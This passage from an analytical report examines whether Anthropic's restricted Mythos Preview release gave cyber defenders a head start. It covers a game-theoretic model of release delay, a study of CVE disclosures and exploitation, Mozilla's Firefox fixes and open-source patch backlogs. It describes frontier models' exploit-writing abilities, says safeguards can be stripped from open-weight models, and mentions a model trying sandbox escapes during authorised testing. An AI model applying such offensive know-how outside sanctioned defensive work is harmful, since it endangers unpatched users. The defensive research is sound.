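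Anthropic decides for itself when the safeguards are good enough, but it has given outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture what Amodei called "employee-like access" to its models. The evaluators can judge the company's reasons much better than outsiders could in April, provided they are free to publish what they find.

Amodei also wanted the government to be able to slow AI development, either by limiting the computing power that companies may use for AI research or by stopping them from training or deploying new models until they had developed safeguards to match. He was open to both but preferred the second, because it would reward companies for building safer technology. A developer could end a pause by improving its safeguards, but a limit on computing power would apply however careful the developer was. New legislation could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing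 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause was necessary. The proposal came weeks after midterm elections in which many voters had turned against AI, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, had promised to make AI regulation a priority.

A law of this kind would rule out most capable open-weight models, because it would let companies release only models with reliable safeguards, and users can remove the safeguards from any model they download. American developers would have to stop publishing such models, which is the opposite of what Huang wants, while Z.ai in Beijing could continue. That would revive Yann LeCun's accusation from a year earlier that closed labs use security scares to regulate open models out of existence. Supporters could answer that a model's danger does not depend on who profits from restricting it, but they would still need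 a way to deal with Chinese releases.

Anthropic's closed-model rivals OpenAI and Google compete closely enough with it to win customers during a six-week delay, and the Joint Commitment they signed in September lets each company choose its own controls. Amodei hoped to influence them by "showing by example that responsible practices are possible", but CyberScoop also took him to mean that Anthropic would not let competitors overtake it. If OpenAI and Google keep releasing models on schedule, Anthropic will find each further week of delay harder to justify to its customers and investors.

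## Whether the head start helped defenders

The game-theoretic model by Landolt and colleagues predicts when a head start like Project Glasswing's should help defenders and roughly how long it should last. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) measures what happened by comparing companies with and without early access.

### A race of unequal length

In the game, an AI lab moves first. It can release a new model to everyone at once, give it to defenders a chosen number of weeks before attackers, or withhold it. A defender and an attacker then race to patch or exploit one to three flaws, each taking one action a week. The defender must find each flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker must find a flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week. Once a patch ships, an attacker who has not found the flaw can write an exploit by working backwards from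 the patch.

An action's capability rate is its probability of succeeding in a given week. Finding flaws, writing exploits, reverse-engineering patches, writing patches and testing patches each have their own rate, while shipping a tested patch always succeeds. A new AI model raises all five rates, and during a head start only the defender gets the higher rates.

In a simplified example with invented rates, suppose the defender must complete three steps (finding, patching and testing) and then spend one week shipping the patch. The attacker must complete two steps, and nobody reverse-engineers patches. If each step has a 25% chance of success each week, it takes four weeks on average. The defender then needs an average of 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 weeks, and the attacker needs 2 × 4 = 8.

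| Weekly chance of success | Defender's average time | Attacker's average time | Chance that the attacker finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% for both | 13 weeks | 8 weeks | 74% |
| 50% for both | 7 weeks | 4 weeks | 81% |
| 50% for the defender, 25% for the attacker | 7 weeks | 8 weeks | 44% |

When both sides get the better model, the attacker's average lead shrinks from five weeks to three, but the attacker wins more often because the defender still needs a full week to ship a fix. When only the defender gets it, the defender is ahead on average, though the attacker still wins 44% of the races. The difference between the two sides' models therefore matters much more than the quality of a model they share.

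A patch protects only the people who install it. Landolt and colleagues assume that the share of users with the patch grows by about 11 percentage points a week, reaching everyone after nine weeks. They based this on the security company Edgescan's estimate that fixing a flaw in the software sector takes about 63 days on average. In their model, each attack does damage in proportion to the share of users still unprotected. If the defender in the example ships a patch in week 7 and the attacker has an exploit in week 8, the exploit still works on eight out of nine users.

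The lab's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a fixed cost for the sales the lab gives up each week that attackers have to wait. The defender's welfare is the negative of the damage from attacks, minus a small amount for the defender's own work. One unit is the damage an exploit does in a week when no user has the patch.

### An estimate of 24 weeks

Nobody has measured the weekly rates directly. Landolt and colleagues estimated them by having GPT-5.1 play five security experts, who read benchmark results and system cards and gave a number for each step. These are the averages for two of Anthropic's models:

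| Weekly chance of success | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | 22% | 31% |
| Writing an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Reverse-engineering a patch | 17% | 29% |
| Writing a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Testing a patch | 29% | 37% |

Exploit-writing improved proportionally more than anything else, which fits Anthropic's reason for withholding the model. At these rates, again ignoring reverse-engineering, a defender with Mythos Preview would need about 10 weeks to ship a patch for a single flaw. An attacker would need about 7 weeks to write an exploit with the same model, or nearly 12 with only Opus 4.6.

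In the full game with two flaws, the lab does best by making attackers wait 24 weeks. Compared with an immediate public release, this delay makes attacks about a fifth less frequent and spares defenders the equivalent of about three and a half weeks of attacks on wholly unpatched users. With one flaw, the best delay is about 12 weeks. When both sides instead receive every improvement from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks become about a quarter more frequent and the defender's welfare hardly changes.

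The case for some delay is stronger than the case for 24 weeks in particular. Landolt and colleagues solved the one-flaw game 150 times for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, varying the rates according to how much the panel disagreed, and a head start was the best choice in 95% of the runs. But the panel's five experts were one model with different instructions, so they could all have been wrong in the same direction. The researchers also had no data on how much a lab loses from a week of delay. They set that loss at a twentieth of a week of full damage, a value they picked from the range in which a temporary delay is the best choice. A lab that considered the loss larger would choose a shorter delay.

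### What the game leaves out

In the game, attackers get the new abilities only when the lab decides, but Anthropic had less control than that. A few outsiders used Mythos Preview from the day of its announcement, and other developers were building comparable models. A 24-week delay starting on 7 April would have ended on 22 September, but Z.ai released GLM-5.3 for download in late August, after about 20 weeks. Some partners had started several weeks before the announcement, so their head start was closer to the recommended 24 weeks. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs to future work, but it would probably shorten the best delay, because waiting protects defenders less if attackers can soon use a rival's model.

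Real patches are also less effective than those in the game, where every patch fixes its flaw and nobody is exposed nine weeks later. In practice, patches sometimes fail, and some users never install them. If one user in ten never updates, attackers with a working exploit can keep attacking those users indefinitely, however long the head start was. Attackers can also reverse-engineer each patch, so a programme that produces many patches helps people who update quickly and can endanger those who don't.

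The game has a single defender who can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real company can do. Most companies also did not have Mythos Preview. For software outside Project Glasswing, defenders and attackers were both using public models, so defenders had no head start unless a partner or Anthropic searched that software for them. The game also allows at most three flaws, which keeps the calculation manageable but leaves out the problem of a maintainer who receives hundreds of reports.

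### Companies with and without Mythos Preview

Mosk studied all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 flaws that appeared only in China's national database. The companies with access were Glasswing's eleven launch partners, Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group was 267 Chinese companies, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could join later. Western companies were less suitable for comparison because some may have gained access in June, when Anthropic admitted about 150 organisations without naming them.

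Mosk compared how each group's monthly disclosures changed between October 2025 and September 2026, which cancels out permanent differences such as the partners' larger size. The comparison would mislead if the partners' disclosures had already been growing faster, but Mosk found no significant difference in trend before they got the model, and no effect when testing an imaginary launch one year earlier.

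Relative to the Chinese companies, the partners' disclosures rose by about 120%. Before the launch, each partner disclosed 29 flaws a month, and afterwards each disclosed about 36 more a month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%. Disclosures of flaws such as missing permission checks, which no automatic test can confirm, rose about as much as those of memory corruption, which AI finds most easily. Adding Russian companies to the comparison did not change the results, since they contributed only ten flaws.

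Companies reserve a CVE number when they accept or confirm a flaw. The median time from reservation to publication fell from 75 days to 22, so the partners do not seem to have been publishing a backlog.

Mosk's estimate is much lower, at about 40%, when the comparison group is 26 large companies outside China. That comparison ends in May, before any of the 26 could have joined Glasswing. The earlier end date may explain most of the difference, because the rise relative to Chinese companies was also smaller in the first two months, at about 27% and 68%. But the largest increases came from June onwards, and there is no comparison with similar Western companies for that period. By then American companies could also use other strong models that Chinese companies could not, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, so some of the doubling may be due to American AI in general. Mosk did check whether Anthropic's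 public models explained the result, and found that a separate effect of Mythos Preview remained.

The records of who found each flaw support both explanations. Staff at the average partner went from about 4 published finds a month to 32, which is strong evidence that the model was producing new discoveries. Yet staff finds account for only a third of the increase, or two fifths on a broader count. Reports by outsiders, who had no access to Mythos Preview, roughly tripled. Most of that growth came from people with no credited finds in 2024. They may have been using public AI models, though Mosk's data doesn't record which tools anyone used.

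Epoch AI (2026) found that the surge in disclosures by 21 large organisations, only some of them in Glasswing, continued into the summer. The organisations published about 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws in June and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly high of about 490 before the Mythos announcement. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell from these figures what caused the surge.

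### More disclosures, but no fewer attacks

Publishing a flaw informs attackers as well as users, so twice as many disclosures could have led to more attacks. Mosk checked this using CISA's and VulnCheck's catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Before the launch, attackers had exploited 1.4% of the partners' flaws by one month after publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the share for Chinese companies.

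The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall even if no attacks are prevented. Suppose companies publish 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4%. If the companies then publish 2,800 and attackers still exploit 14, the share drops to 0.5%. Something similar seems to have happened here. Both before and after the launch, the partners disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Mosk attributes the falling share to the larger number of disclosures and describes the fall as suggestive.

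The zero-day results support the same conclusion. The share of the partners' flaws that attackers were already using at publication fell by about 70% relative to Chinese companies and about 60% relative to the 26 large companies elsewhere, but the number of such flaws stayed at about four a month. If the partners had been fixing flaws just before attackers could use them, that number should have fallen. The share would have fallen anyway, because companies often discover a zero-day by noticing an attack, whereas a model that reads code mostly finds flaws nobody has used.

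The head start may still have helped. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September, and with only four zero-days a month, even a large drop would be hard to detect. Mosk's counts rule out a doubling of exploited flaws, but not a moderate rise or fall.

In the study, the extra disclosures did not visibly help attackers. The new flaws were rated just as likely to be exploited as the old ones under a standard scoring system. Public exploit code for the partners' flaws grew by about two thirds relative to the 26 large companies, keeping pace with disclosures. Attackers may have had more usable flaws than time to use them. If so, the result could change as AI does more of their work.

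The comparison with China is weaker for attacks than for disclosures. Only eight of the Chinese companies' flaws in the main study period were known to have been exploited within three months of publication. Exploitation of Chinese products also comes to light later, at a median of 175 days after publication, while the median for the partners' products is the day of publication. Since 2021, Chinese law has required companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days and has restricted what they may share abroad. Mosk found no sign that China tightened these rules in 2026, a change that would have distorted the comparison.

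Anthropic also chose its partners because their software was important, so other companies might have benefited less from the model. The study has no data on when users installed the patches, and it covers little of the period since GLM-5.3's release, which includes the autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks. Its analysis of attacks within a month includes flaws published up to August, but its comparison with China for attacks within three months stops at flaws published in June.

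### Outside researchers turn to other code

Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for reporting flaws. After the launch, researchers who specialised in the partners' software competed with in-house teams that had a much better model. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with at least one flaw in 2024. Those who had worked only on partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies. They were no less likely to be active in a given month.

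The 57% decline is small in absolute terms because most researchers have few credited finds. For the 981 people who had done more than half their work on partners' code, it amounts to about one fewer flaw per person every two years. Their reports on that code had already been falling gradually during 2025, so competition from Mythos Preview may not explain the whole decline. To the extent that it does, companies outside Glasswing benefited from the programme, since experienced researchers spent more of their effort on those companies' software.

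Mosk counted credited flaws and had no data on researchers' earnings. At least one programme is making bounties harder to earn. Attack & Defense, a blog about Firefox security, announced that researchers must now supply a simple, reproducible test case to be paid. Mozilla also reserves seven days for its own automated tools to find new flaws, because outsiders had been racing those tools, so someone who spots a new flaw within that week may earn nothing.

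### Firefox and its 271 fixes

Mosk found no evidence that the extra discoveries slowed repairs. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes outsiders' reports to software makers, records when it reports each flaw and when the maker ships a fix. The partners did not become slower than other companies, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions still took a median of one day after publication to pass fixes on to their users.

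But these figures include only published flaws. Anthropic did not say in its May update how many of the more than 10,000 serious flaws found through Project Glasswing had been patched. Mosk's results imply only about 470 extra disclosures a month, of all severities, from 13 companies. Many of the 10,000 must therefore have been waiting for a fix or for publication, and Mosk accepts that secret flaws may take much longer to fix.

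Mozilla reported fixing 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. According to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, a single release fixed the 271 bugs credited to the model. Mozilla rated 180 of them high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Outsiders reported another 41 bugs. The remaining 111 were found in roughly equal parts with Mythos Preview, other AI models, and methods such as fuzzing.

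Mozilla cannot say how many attacks the 271 fixes prevented. Its staff rate a bug as high-severity if it makes the browser misuse memory in certain ways, and they generally don't check whether anyone could build an exploit from it. An attacker would also usually need several flaws to get through Firefox's layers of protection. The logs showed that the model repeatedly tried to escape the sandbox in one way and failed, because Mozilla had redesigned that part of the browser after outsiders used the same approach. The redesign blocked a whole family of attacks without a separate patch for each.

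Mozilla had also improved the way it used models to find bugs. Before it got Mythos Preview, it had built a system that ran Opus 4.6 on many files at once, had the model confirm each suspected bug with a test, and discarded duplicates. Fixes had risen to 60 or 70 a month in February and March. Mozilla then put Mythos Preview into this working system. A company without such a system would have spent part of its head start building one.

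More than 100 people contributed code to the repairs, and Mozilla described long days over several months. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* warned other projects that they might have to put everything else aside, but it also said that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." They can win that way only if the supply of serious flaws runs low. In November, researchers using OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more high-severity flaws in Firefox. Some may be in code written since April, but the result suggests that each stronger model will find more flaws and that defenders will need a head start each time.

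### Reports waiting for maintainers

Mozilla owns its code and pays engineers to repair it. Many open-source projects depend on volunteers, and their progress has been much slower. Anthropic published its first totals for open-source flaws found by Claude models in May, and Anthropic updated them in November:

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
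| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of unpatched flaws tripled even though the share patched doubled. Recently reported flaws account for only part of this backlog. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have been unpatched more than five months later, well past the usual 90 days. These figures are approximate because Anthropic may miss patches that maintainers release without an advisory. *About this dashboard* (2026) also notes that Anthropic later removed many duplicates from its totals.

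Maintainers had patched a larger share of the serious flaws. By 22 May, they had fixed 75 (14%) of the 530 that Anthropic counted as high or critical severity. Anthropic reported that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, but this early average leaves out slower fixes that are still unfinished.

Companies that used AI on their own code patched flaws faster than open-source projects did. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, a public model. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these companies fixing their own software, while open-source reports have to go through coordinated disclosure and usually wait for a volunteer. In this case, having staff who could change the code seems to have mattered more than having the most capable model.

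Anthropic checks many reports before sending them, but that also takes time. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers after such a check. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 reports without one, in some cases because maintainers asked for unchecked findings. Maintainers therefore had to work out for themselves whether the flaw was real in nearly two thirds of the reports they received from Anthropic.

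They also have to decide which reports are urgent, and the model's severity ratings are often too high. By May reviewers had examined 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws, but only 62.4% as high or critical. Reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's ratings on 89% of the first 198 reports, which were evidently not typical. If the 62.4% rate held for all 6,202 open-source flaws that the model had rated high or critical by May, nearly 3,900 of them would still be serious.

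Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found an even larger gap between the model's ratings and those of maintainers. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two categories and maintainers put 51.3% there. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, also doubted Anthropic's rate of valid findings, because the public ledger listed 245 withdrawn entries and 202 fixed ones. The withdrawn count is weaker evidence because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details and creates a new one. Garrity's stronger objection is that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws when its ledger showed 202.

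Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. VulnCheck heard much the same from open-source projects and from the teams that handle security reports at software companies. Slower reporting gives maintainers time to write proper patches but leaves more known flaws waiting for Anthropic to report them.

In Landolt and colleagues' game, how fast defenders write and test patches affects the damage from attacks more than how fast they find flaws. Anthropic's initial funding favoured finding flaws. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support towards disclosing and fixing flaws and deploying patches. By then, its partners were also using Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release, which prevents some flaws from reaching users.

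Other people are meanwhile finding flaws in Anthropic's queue. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If an attacker finds one first, the maintainer may learn of it only after a break-in. Since late August, attackers have been able to search the same public code with GLM-5.3.
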